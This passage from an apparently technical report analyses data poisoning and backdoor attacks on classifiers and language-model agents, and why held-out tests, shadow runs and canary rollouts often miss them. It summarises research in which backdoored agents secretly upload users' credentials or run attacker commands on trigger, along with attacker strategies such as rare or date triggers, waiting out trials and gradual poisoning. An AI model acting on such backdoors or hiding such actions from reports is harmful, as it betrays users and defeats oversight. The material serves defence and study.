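A regression suite may contain the target by chance, but a suite of 1,000 files drawn from ordinary traffic has only about a 1% chance of including one of the attacker's files. The suite is a better defence if an analyst added the targeted family deliberately, for instance after an earlier incident. A short suite of easy cases also has an advantage over the held-out test. The vendor expects the candidate to pass every case, so a single failure attracts attention, whereas in the held-out test it would be hard to notice among 490 others.

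### When the affected region is not rare for everyone

The probability p is an average over all the vendor's customers, so the probability for a single customer can be much higher. Suppose one customer sends 100 of the million daily requests, and the trigger is a component of its in-house software that appears in a tenth of its files and nowhere else. Then p is still 1 in 100,000 across all traffic, but the probability for this customer is 1 in 10.

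The overall held-out set would contain about one file from the customer, so the score would stay the same. A separate test on 100 labelled files from this customer would reveal the poisoning much better, because the vendor would see about 15 errors instead of the usual five or so. The customer might also complain, especially if the poisoning makes the classifier block the customer's own software.

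Separate tests can therefore catch poisoning if the vendor divides the traffic so that the affected files are common in one of the groups. This is expensive, because labelling 100 files from each of 10,000 such customers means labelling a million files. Separate tests also can't catch a trigger that appears in no customer's ordinary traffic, which is the kind a careful malware author would choose.

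### Can a model learn one exception without side effects?

Poisoning a linear classifier can leave its answers on ordinary inputs unchanged. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds the results to get w·x, and answers according to whether the sum is positive or negative. Suppose one feature is zero in every ordinary file, and the attacker's training file uses only that feature. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that the poisoned model then agrees with the clean one on all ordinary inputs.

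The weights split into two parts, w = w₀ + w_u, where w_u is the weight on the unused feature. Training minimises the errors plus a penalty on the squared length of w. The two parts are at right angles, so ‖w‖² = ‖w₀‖² + ‖w_u‖², and training can fit each part separately. Ordinary files determine w₀, just as they would have without the poison, and the attacker's file determines w_u. On any ordinary file w_u·x is zero, so w_u does not affect the model's output.

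Ordinary files never contain the feature, so in this case p is zero as well as q. No random sample of ordinary files, however large, could distinguish the two models.

When ordinary data do use the feature, Peinemann and colleagues give only an upper bound on the poisoned model's risk on clean data, meaning its average departure from the best possible predictor. With one poisoned example among n, this risk is at most n/(n − 1) times the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. For a million examples that factor is almost exactly one, but the bound is useful only if the model fits the mixture well.

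Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask more generally when a model has room for an extra rule. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. A spam filter with spare capacity could learn both what spam looks like and that any message with a certain hidden mark is not spam, which they describe as learning two classifiers in one.

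They also prove that no attack can succeed on some natural problems. One of their results assumes that a wide gap separates the two classes, that the trigger moves an input by no more than that gap, and that the learner considers only classifiers that keep the classes well apart. Once the training set contains enough poison, no such classifier can fit the whole set. But the vendor would find the evidence in the training errors, not in the held-out score.

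Neural networks have no comparably simple proof, but some experimental evidence supports the claim. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, studied three kinds of backdoor in classifiers of traffic signs and small photographs. Their results indicate that training on the poisoned images did not improve performance on the clean ones, or vice versa, which suggests that the network learns two largely separate tasks. This only partly supports a small q, because their definition of incompatibility also covers cases in which the poisoned images make performance on clean ones worse.

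The research literature probably makes side effects look rarer than they are. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines the attacker's goals with two conditions, one of which is that clean accuracy stays close to that of an unpoisoned model. Researchers who design attacks to meet this condition have little reason to publish attacks that fail it. Real attackers may be less skilled or know less about the vendor's model and data. In the study by Dolejš and colleagues, the worst batch lowered the detector's accuracy by more than three points.

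Promotion gates force attackers to keep the net damage to ordinary files small. If the vendor allows a margin of half a point, as in the earlier example, its held-out test will reject nearly every candidate whose true accuracy has fallen by more than that. But half a point is 5,000 extra errors a day, and the attacker in the example needs only ten.

### How an attack differs from an ordinary rare failure

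Every large system has rare failures that its tests miss, and engineers often accept them because they usually stay rare. In a system that handles a million requests a day, a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 requests causes about ten errors a day, and that rate holds unless people start using the system differently. Testing inputs in proportion to their use makes sense under these conditions, because the faults most likely to escape the tests are also the ones that do the least harm. Drug trials depend on a similar stability, since approving a drug doesn't change the rate of its side effects.

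An attacker who learns how the vendor tests can then choose how rare to make the trigger. If the vendor tests 10,000 random files, a trigger that occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 will often escape detection. If the vendor tests 300,000, the attacker can pick a rarer trigger, probably with little extra effort. Enlarging the sample does not help if the trigger is a feature that ordinary files never use.

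The attacker can also raise p after promotion by releasing more malware. Ten files a day during the tests might become 5,000 a day once the candidate is in full service. The model would not have changed, and 95.1% would still be a fair estimate of its score on traffic from the week of the tests.

The order of moves also matters in theory. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who must decide whether a given input is a trigger, and they require the trigger to be random. They write that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be "too easy" if the attacker could choose the trigger. A vendor can't make attackers who write their own malware use random triggers, but it can keep its regression suite secret and change the cases often so that attackers can't design around them. Keeping the random sample secret helps much less, because an attacker only needs to know that it resembles ordinary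 traffic.

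## Backdoors, single-target poisoning and subpopulation poisoning compared

The p + q bound holds for every kind of targeted poisoning, but the attacker gets a small p in different ways. With a backdoor, the attacker controls how often ordinary inputs contain the trigger by choosing the trigger. With single-target poisoning, p is the frequency of one input, which may be zero until the attacker first sends it. With subpopulation poisoning, p is determined by the size of a group that already exists in ordinary traffic.

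Backdoors take up two rows below because some triggers never occur in ordinary inputs, while others are everyday words or names.

| Kind | What the attacker must control | What marks the affected region | Does ordinary traffic enter it? | Gate with the best chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor, artificial trigger | Some training data, and the input at the time of the attack | A feature that ordinary inputs lack | Almost never | None, unless a tester guesses the trigger |
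| Backdoor, ordinary trigger | Some training data; users may supply the trigger themselves | A word, name or file path that some users already have | Yes, at a rate that depends on the trigger | Shadow run, or a slice for those users, if someone checks the outputs |
| Single-target poisoning | Some training data, and knowledge of the target in advance | One particular input or a handful | Only when somebody submits one of them | Regression suite that contains the target |
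| Subpopulation poisoning | Some training data resembling the group, usually with wrong labels | Membership of a natural group | Yes, whenever a member turns up | Slice for that group, with correct labels |

### Backdoors

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign model that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a small sticker. Their attacker controlled the whole training process. The same year, Chen and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker who can only add training examples may do almost as well. About 50 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 90% on face recognition.

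An artificial trigger such as the sticker suits malware authors, who build the files themselves. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave on other people's inputs will find it harder to use.

Triggers made of ordinary words avoid that difficulty. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied agents, which are language models that can use software tools such as web search. Each trigger is a set of one to five everyday terms from a field, and a query containing all of them, in any order, activates the backdoor. One trigger is "OBS", the name of a program for streaming video, and another is "caregiver" together with "support". When the backdoor is activated, the agent answers the user's question and also sends stored personal data to the attacker.

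Each extra word in the trigger lowers p, which makes the backdoor harder to find by chance but also reduces the number of victims. An assistant for carers would probably receive "caregiver" and "support" in the same query quite often, so a shadow run on its traffic would set off that backdoor repeatedly. The team would have to examine the agent's tool use to notice it, because the written answers would still be helpful.

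### Single targets

In *Poison Frogs* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues made a network misclassify one chosen image by adding slightly altered images to its training data. These images were correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not expose them. One poisoned image was enough when they retrained only the last part of an existing network, and about 50 were enough when they retrained all of it. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues extended this kind of attack to networks trained from scratch on very large image collections. The StingRay attack applied the idea to Android malware, among other targets.

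For the vendor in the running example, the target is one file. If customers submit it once a day among a million requests, the 10,000 held-out files have about a 1% chance of including it. If the file is malware that the attacker has not yet released, the chance is zero.

A regression suite built from past incidents is more promising, though its usefulness depends on which file the attacker wants the model to pass. If the attacker reuses malware that the vendor has already caught, the suite may contain that exact file, and the candidate model would then fail, but the suite will not contain new malware. The attacker also has to choose the file before the vendor trains the model, which is awkward for malware authors who keep editing their programs, because the poisoning may not affect an edited version.

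### Natural groups and rare natural inputs

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021). They defined groups by recorded attributes or by clustering similar inputs, then added mislabelled training examples that resembled the chosen group. The attacker does not need to control the inputs at the time of use or know any of them individually.

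Of the three attacks, the vendor has the best chance of detecting subpopulation poisoning, but the slices of test data it checks have to match the group the attacker targeted. A cluster of similar files may span several malware families, and a modest drop in accuracy in each family could look like chance.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) targeted groups of inputs so rare that neither the training data nor the test data contained them. They call these attacks "edge-case backdoors", although the attacker adds no trigger to the input. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a digit classifier to label sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and a sentiment classifier to label praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Testing on the standard held-out data could not reveal any of these errors.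 A separate test on aeroplanes could not reveal the first error either, unless it included planes in Southwest's colours.

Their definition requires every chosen input x to have a probability P(x) of at most p, for some small p above zero. This limits each input separately but not the total probability of the affected region, so a large collection of rare inputs could still make up a noticeable share of traffic.

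Wang and colleagues simulated federated learning with between 200 and 80,000 clients, and the attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of the clients were hostile. When they gave some honest clients the same rare inputs with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five tasks, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of those inputs. They suggest that honest training on the same inputs erases the backdoor. Rarity therefore helps the attacker plant the change and hide it, and an attacker who chose a common group would have to outweigh many correct examples.

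An input that never occurs naturally would have a p of zero and escape every random test. Wang and colleagues exclude this case because software that looks for unfamiliar inputs detects such inputs more easily than rare natural ones. An artificial trigger can look odd when it arrives in live traffic, while a photograph of an airliner looks normal.

Filtering out unusual contributions can also remove useful honest ones. In one test the server used Krum, a rule that accepts the client update most similar to the others. Krum blocked attackers who could only change their own data, but it also rejected every update from ten honest clients whose correctly labelled pictures of the same planes were the data most likely to undo the attack. Krum made the attack stronger when attackers could edit their updates directly, because it sometimes chose the poisoned update and ignored the honest ones.

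Wider networks learned the edge-case behaviour more easily than narrower ones, but the narrower networks did worse at their main task. This fits Manoj and Blum's account of spare capacity, and it means that a team choosing a smaller model for safety would lose accuracy.

### Label flipping, which clean tests usually see

Random label flipping is a useful contrast because it damages a model broadly. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared it with a backdoor on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. For label flipping, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on the same percentages of training images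 and labelled all the stamped images as one class.

Label flipping reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points and that of a linear support vector machine by 2.8 to 6.6. The backdoor left most of the models close to their clean scores, and its attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. A gate that rejected any accuracy loss above one percentage point would have stopped 12 of the 18 label-flipped models but only two of the 18 backdoored ones, both support vector machines trained with 20% poison, which is a very high rate for an outsider to achieve.

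The six label-flipped models that would have passed were all random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They lost at most 0.75 points, even with a fifth of the labels wrong. A good held-out score therefore does not prove that the training labels are clean, even when the errors are spread at random.

Label flipping is also a method that can be used in different types of attack. An attacker who flips labels within one malware family is carrying out subpopulation poisoning, and the model's overall score will barely change.

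### Why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vendor could dilute poison by collecting more clean data, as rates such as 5% or 20% suggest. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training sets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models.

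The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because larger models were also trained on more clean text, the researchers repeated the test on the two smaller models with half and double the clean text, and the attack remained about as effective.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

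Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, barely changed its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned version with the original on eight standard benchmarks. Individual scores changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, and the average by less than 0.1. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the researchers' own run of the unpoisoned model had scored 1.5 points above its published score.

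Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it contains no evidence about a phrase that never appears in it. In the extreme case of the linear classifier in Peinemann and colleagues' proof, ordinary files have no influence on the weight of a feature they don't use. The federated experiments also support this explanation, since honest data that included the attacker's chosen inputs weakened the attack. Clean text still has some effect, though. The language-switching backdoor slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone.

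If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, large training sets favour the attacker. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough and analysts read a random 10,000 documents before each retraining. In a training set of one million, they have a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned document. In a set of 100 million, the chance is about 2.5%. To get back to 92%, they would have to read a million documents, while the attacker would still need only 250.

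The figure of 250 comes from simple behaviours in language models and may be quite wrong for a malware classifier. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining (the initial training) also did not last through post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns the model into an assistant.

### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that did survive. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text. The developer then post-trains the model on clean data to make an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The attacker wants the agent to write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program when the trigger appears.

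They trained models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages, using example answers, preferences between answers, and automatically scored command-line tasks.

One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks that ordinary text does not contain. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", and the test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents. Users who work with such paths supply the trigger themselves. The results below are for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs, with the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

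| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, success within 32 samples | Ordinary trigger, success per sample | Rare trigger, success within 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

"Within 32 samples" means the researchers had the agent answer each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any answer contained the malicious command. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for one success among many attempts, but it gives higher figures than the usual attack success rate. In a single answer, the largest agent obeyed the ordinary trigger about half the time. With the other style of document, the 4-billion-parameter agents reached only 3.2% within 32 samples.

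Clean tests showed almost no sign of the poisoning. Given 300 command-line requests without triggers, the post-trained agents wrote the malicious command in 0.0% of samples. Before post-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

After post-training, Hu and colleagues also measured how often the first token of the agent's command matched the reference answer. The poisoned agents scored 67.2% and the unpoisoned one 64.6%, so a rule that promotes the higher-scoring model would have chosen a poisoned agent. The poison probably did not improve the agents. The gap is about eight of the 300 requests, each score has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, and there was only one unpoisoned run. The unpoisoned agent also matched the reference command exactly slightly more often, at 11.9% against 11.5%.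 When two models score this closely, a "promote if better" rule is choosing between them by chance.

A shadow run could detect the backdoor better than these benchmarks, at least for the ordinary trigger. At an organisation whose file paths contain the name, the largest agent would write the malicious command about half the time when given requests like those in the experiment, and anyone who read the logged commands would see it. For a provider with a broad customer base, such paths might be extremely rare overall but common at one customer.

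Some agents with the rare-string backdoor also wrote the malicious command when the trigger was removed from the test prompts, in up to 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a shadow run of a million similar requests would produce up to 600 malicious commands. Automatic screening of commands could find them, but they would barely change average scores.

Even a developer who knew the trigger could underestimate the backdoor by testing before post-training. At that stage, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter models, and individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage, which trained the models on the conversation format they needed to act as agents.

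These experiments complicate the idea of a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The attack never worked with 250 documents. With 50,000 and the rare trigger, it succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts in the small, medium and large agents. Each figure comes from one run, and Hu and colleagues found wide variation between runs elsewhere, so these results can't settle how the required number changes with model size. They do suggest that a complicated behaviour that must survive post-training needs far more poison than producing gibberish does. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, which is a lot of writing to get into a training set.

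### SilentCall and its clean reference model

Researchers can approximate the clean counterpart in the p + q bound by training a reference model with the same recipe on data they know to be clean. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker in that study trains and publishes the whole model, so the results are better evidence of what benchmarks reveal once a backdoor is in place than of how an outsider could poison a vendor's data.

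The experiment began with 3,181 conversations in which an agent carries out software tasks. Each conversation had a clean copy and a poisoned copy. The poisoned copy had a different system date, which served as the trigger, and an extra tool call (an instruction to run a program) that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The poisoned model trained on both copies, while the reference model trained only on the clean ones.

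When the trigger was present, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests, and at the standard setting their replies never mentioned the call. Without the trigger, they made the call on at most 0.6% of requests. They also chose the right tool call for ordinary requests slightly more often than the reference models did (88.0% versus 87.7% at the smaller size, and 89.3% versus 87.5% at the larger).

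Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on the models. The table compares the reference models with the poisoned models that had the same kind of training, and includes some of the largest differences.

| Benchmark | 4 billion, reference | 4 billion, poisoned | 8 billion, reference | 8 billion, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 18 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.0 | 61.7 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
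| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 67.3 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 11.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 76.6 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 |

Both poisoned models would pass a gate on the average score but fail one that allowed a loss of up to five points on any single benchmark. The smaller model would fail on MMLU and HellaSwag, and the larger on BBQ. These losses are some evidence against the claim that the backdoor leaves no trace on standard benchmarks.

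It is weak evidence, because the poison may not have caused the differences. Each model size had only one reference model, and the poisoned models trained on twice as many examples. Clean fine-tuning alone also changed scores much more. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smaller model's score fell from 94.4 to 65.9 after clean fine-tuning. A team used to such large changes would have little reason to suspect an attack when BBQ fell by eight points. The same paper describes detection methods that worked better than benchmarks, such as checking each tool call before it runs.

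Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data it takes to install the backdoor, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it happened often with about 1,000 or more.

The share of poison predicted success less well. Runs with 35% to 45% poison succeeded less often (6 of 17) than runs with 25% to 35% (22 of 48). Success rose with the share overall, but the runs with the highest shares also had many poisoned examples.

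Attack success near the threshold depended partly on chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples ended with attack success rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had produced a working backdoor.

The sweep also shows that side effects grow when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. When they did not, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. With only 795 clean examples, the median model made the malicious call on 94% of ordinary requests, and almost any test that inspected tool calls would have caught the backdoor.

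SilentCall's attacker had to supply the clean examples that kept q small by teaching the model when to behave normally. An attacker who adds a thousand poisoned files to a vendor's training set of several million does not need to supply clean ones, because the vendor's own clean files already outnumber the poisoned files by thousands to one.

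## Attackers who wait out live trials or spread poison over many retraining rounds

SilentCall's poisoned agents passed benchmarks that used inputs collected in advance. Shadow runs and canary rollouts use live requests, which are far more numerous and so more likely to include the attacker's chosen inputs. These trials can still miss the attack if the attacker waits until they end to send those inputs. An attacker can also spread the poison over many retraining rounds, so that no candidate looks much worse than the one before it.

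### What live traffic adds

If a file has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling in the affected region, the vendor's held-out set contains 0.1 affected files on average, while a day of shadow traffic contains about ten. Live requests are also current and include their real context, such as the customer's account, the file path and today's date. A malware family released this week can turn up in a shadow run but not in a test set collected last month.

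Those ten requests are hard to find. If the incumbent handles them correctly, all ten appear among the day's 20,000 disagreements, most of which are ordinary churn. Analysts who check a random 400 disagreements have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. They would have to check about 5,200 for a 95% chance.

The vendor cares most about files that the incumbent flags and the candidate passes, so it can narrow the search to those. If they make up half of the disagreements, checking about 2,600 of them gives the same 95% chance. At ten minutes a file, that is more than 430 hours of work for one day of traffic.

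An analyst who finds one of the ten files will see malware that the candidate wrongly passes, which is hard to tell apart from the thousands of ordinary new mistakes the candidate makes every day. Grouping similar files would help, since ten related files that all changed from "malicious" to "benign" are more suspicious than one. Such a group is not conclusive evidence of poisoning, because ordinary churn can also affect similar files together.

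The canary rollout includes fewer affected requests, about 3.5 of the 350,000 it handles in seven days, and has a 3% chance of including none. If the vendor assigns whole customers to the canary and all the affected files come from one customer, that chance rises to about 95%.

During the canary, the candidate's answers take effect, so an affected request can cause an infection that a customer reports. That report may be the vendor's best evidence of the problem, because three or four affected requests are far too few to shift the monitored metrics.

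A shadow run also can't reveal a flaw that the incumbent already has. If the incumbent learned from poison added to the training data several rounds ago, both versions pass the attacker's files and the log records no disagreement.

### An attacker who waits

The figures of ten and 3.5 assume that affected files are already circulating. If only the attacker can supply the trigger, both counts are zero until the attacker acts, however long or large the trial is. A four-week canary would include about 14 affected requests if the malware were already circulating, but none if the attacker had not yet released it.

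The attacker can wait longer than any plausible trial, so they don't need to know the vendor's schedule. If they test the backdoor first, they leave a file in the vendor's logs, but it would be only one disagreement among 20,000.

Waiting leaves the attacker less time to act. In the running example, a promoted model has about a week of full service before its successor finishes its own canary. The attacker must act in that week or rely on later candidates to learn the same behaviour, which they may do if the vendor keeps old files in the training set. If the vendor trains only on the last 12 weeks of files, the poison disappears after 12 weeks unless the attacker keeps submitting more, and each submission is another chance for someone to notice.

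Longer trials also keep customers dependent on an older model that was trained on less of the current malware. The vendor can instead promote the candidate on time and keep examining disagreements and incident reports afterwards, which shortens an attack but does not prevent its first successes.

### Dates and future events as triggers

Some triggers don't require the attacker to send anything at the chosen time. SilentCall's trigger was a system date in 2026. An agent with this trigger could pass every live trial before that year and then start uploading credentials for all its users.

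According to Pallakonda and colleagues, the backdoors in *Future events as backdoor triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) were triggered by news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. No test set collected before the cutoff can contain those headlines.

A shadow run helps with this kind of trigger because live requests arrive after the cutoff and may mention current news. A backdoor that responds to any recent headline could therefore fire during the trial, but one that responds to a particular event next year could not.

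Date triggers are easier to test for than event triggers because a tester can change the date. The vendor could replay stored requests with the system date moved forward and inspect the agent's tool calls. SilentCall's agents responded to their trigger almost every time, so a single request dated 2026 would almost certainly have exposed them. If the trigger were one particular day, testing every day of the coming year with one request each would take only 365 runs. This takes so little computing that any team deploying an agent that reads the date should do it.

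Searching for a trigger takes many more tests when it combines several conditions. If a backdoor needs a certain day and one of 10,000 customer accounts, there are 3.65 million combinations to test over a year. Adding a choice of 100 topics raises that to 365 million. Pallakonda and colleagues note that their training procedure does not depend on the date, and that any condition the model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic, could be the trigger instead.

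Changing the date can also make a request unrealistic. If the tester moves the system date to next year, the file dates, software versions and news in the request stay the same, so a backdoor that depends on several of these clues together may stay inactive. To test for a backdoor triggered by a future event, the tester would have to guess what reports of the event will say. Invented headlines might activate a backdoor that responds to anything unfamiliar, but they are unlikely to match a specific event.

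Pallakonda and colleagues call for tests that vary the context, the available tools and the sampling randomness, and that concentrate on conditions where the model's behaviour begins to shift. They consider how to design such a test an open question. Their evidence covers only one trigger and one malicious command.

A classifier that receives only a file cannot tell the current date, so a date trigger would have to rely on something in the file, such as a recorded build date. The vendor can change that field in test files. But malware authors can also set it to any value, so for them it is no different from any other artificial trigger.

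### Small losses that add up

An attacker who gradually changes the model exploits gates that compare each candidate only with the current model. Such gates do help against obvious damage. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models in production and keeps the previous version whenever the new one scores worse. In seven scenarios with increasingly noisy training data, including label swaps and false premises, the system kept or improved its score while simple retraining got steadily worse. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the system finished 43 percentage points ahead of simple retraining.

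That rule prevents the measured score from falling, but it does not protect behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Most teams also allow small losses so that they don't reject good candidates by chance.

Suppose the vendor has 400 correctly labelled files from the attacker's malware family, and the current model catches 380 of them. Because the sample is small, the vendor accepts a candidate that catches as many as 12 fewer files than the model it would replace, a loss of three percentage points. Each week the attacker adds enough poison to make the next candidate miss ten more files. Ignoring chance variation, the results are as follows.

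| Week | Files caught | Change from the incumbent | Change from week 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 380 (95%) | – | – |
| 1 | 370 (92.5%) | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 2 | 360 (90%) | −2.5 points | −5 points |
| 6 | 320 (80%) | −2.5 points | −15 points |
| 18 | 200 (50%) | −2.5 points | −45 points |

Every candidate passes the comparison with the incumbent, and after 18 weeks the model misses half the family. If the vendor also compared each candidate with the week 0 model under the same three-point limit, it would reject the second candidate.

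The comparison with a fixed baseline has to measure accuracy on this family separately. Even if the family made up 1 in 1,000 files, a 45-point drop in accuracy on it over 18 weeks would lower overall accuracy by only 0.045 points, which a check of the overall score would miss whether its baseline was fixed or moving.

### The "boiling frog" experiments

The best-known evidence for gradual poisoning comes from network security. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector that monitors a large computer network for traffic floods meant to overwhelm a target. They called their gradual strategy "Boiling Frog", after the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating slowly.

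The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main directions in which data vary, to learn how traffic on the network's links normally rises and falls together. It raises an alarm when new traffic departs too far from that pattern. The attacker sends extra traffic along the route they plan to flood later, so that the detector learns to treat variation on that route as normal.

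*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest account. The detector it describes retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any five-minute period it had flagged as abnormal. Its only protection against poison was therefore its own previous version. Without poison, it missed 3.67% of floods.

When the attacker raised the average traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. With growth of 15% a week, it missed more than 70% in the same time. With growth of 2% a week, the miss rate took longer to pass 50%, but did so within ten weeks.

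An attacker who did all the poisoning in one week needed an immediate increase of roughly 18% to reach 50%. Growth of 5% a week compounds to a similar total, about 16% over three weeks, but the gradual attacker has the advantage that no week shows a large jump. On the three slowest schedules (1%, 2% and 5%), the detector discarded only about 5% of the poisoned traffic. On the fastest, it discarded more at first, but after a month it had trained on enough poison that its rejection rate fell to the same level.

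These results come from simulated traffic whose general pattern is the same every week. Nelson chose it because the detector works best under those conditions, and argues that an attack that succeeds against it there could probably succeed under more realistic conditions. The experiments also had no promotion gate. A vendor that tested each new detector against a fixed set of simulated floods on every route might well have noticed that the detector missed half the floods on one route.

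Better training methods can slow this kind of attack. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) replaced the detector's calculations with versions that extreme values affect less. For example, it measures spread by the median distance from the median, which stays bounded unless at least half of the values are corrupt. In Nelson's tests, with poison growing by 1% or 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. With faster growth, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it detected and discarded more of the poison. It performed slightly worse than the original detector when there was no poison.

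Other detectors may be harder to mislead gradually. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as they run, and found them more robust to such poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* proves limits for a simpler detector that measures distance from the average of its training data. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. The paper studies conditions including limited control over the traffic and a cap on the false alarm rate.

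### Poison that prepares the model for later damage

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that poison can make a model fragile while its score stays steady. They studied systems that update one model continuously instead of training each version from scratch. In the preparation phase, the attacker tries to make the model highly sensitive to a later batch of training data while keeping its validation loss within a tolerance γ of the starting value, so that monitoring detects nothing unusual.

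In the most striking result, an image classifier's accuracy was 83.38% before the attack and 82.09% after 1,000 poisoned updates. One more update, on a batch of clean data, then cut it to 27.66%. Without those earlier updates, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy to 72.07%.

This experiment simulated federated learning with a powerful attacker, who could see the model's current state and edit the updates sent to the server. When the attacker could only make slight changes to training images, the largest average drop was about 12 points. When only a tenth of the images in each batch were poisoned, the final drop was about six points.

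The damage was also general, so the model would fail any held-out test run after the last update. The experiment is more worrying for systems that update live without an acceptance test than for a vendor that tests a finished candidate. Still, it shows that a good score after one round is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next round's data. If the vendor retrains from scratch each week, that removes the fragile state, though the poisoned files may remain in the training set.

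There is less evidence on gradual poisoning that is both targeted and subject to promotion gates. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports experiments that split sets of small photographs into 100 tasks, trained models on the tasks in sequence and poisoned ten of them at random. The poisoning often did not show in broad measures such as accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research. The arithmetic of relative limits is certain, but it is unknown how easily an outsider could steer a modern malware classifier by 2.5 points a week.

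### A fixed baseline and what it costs

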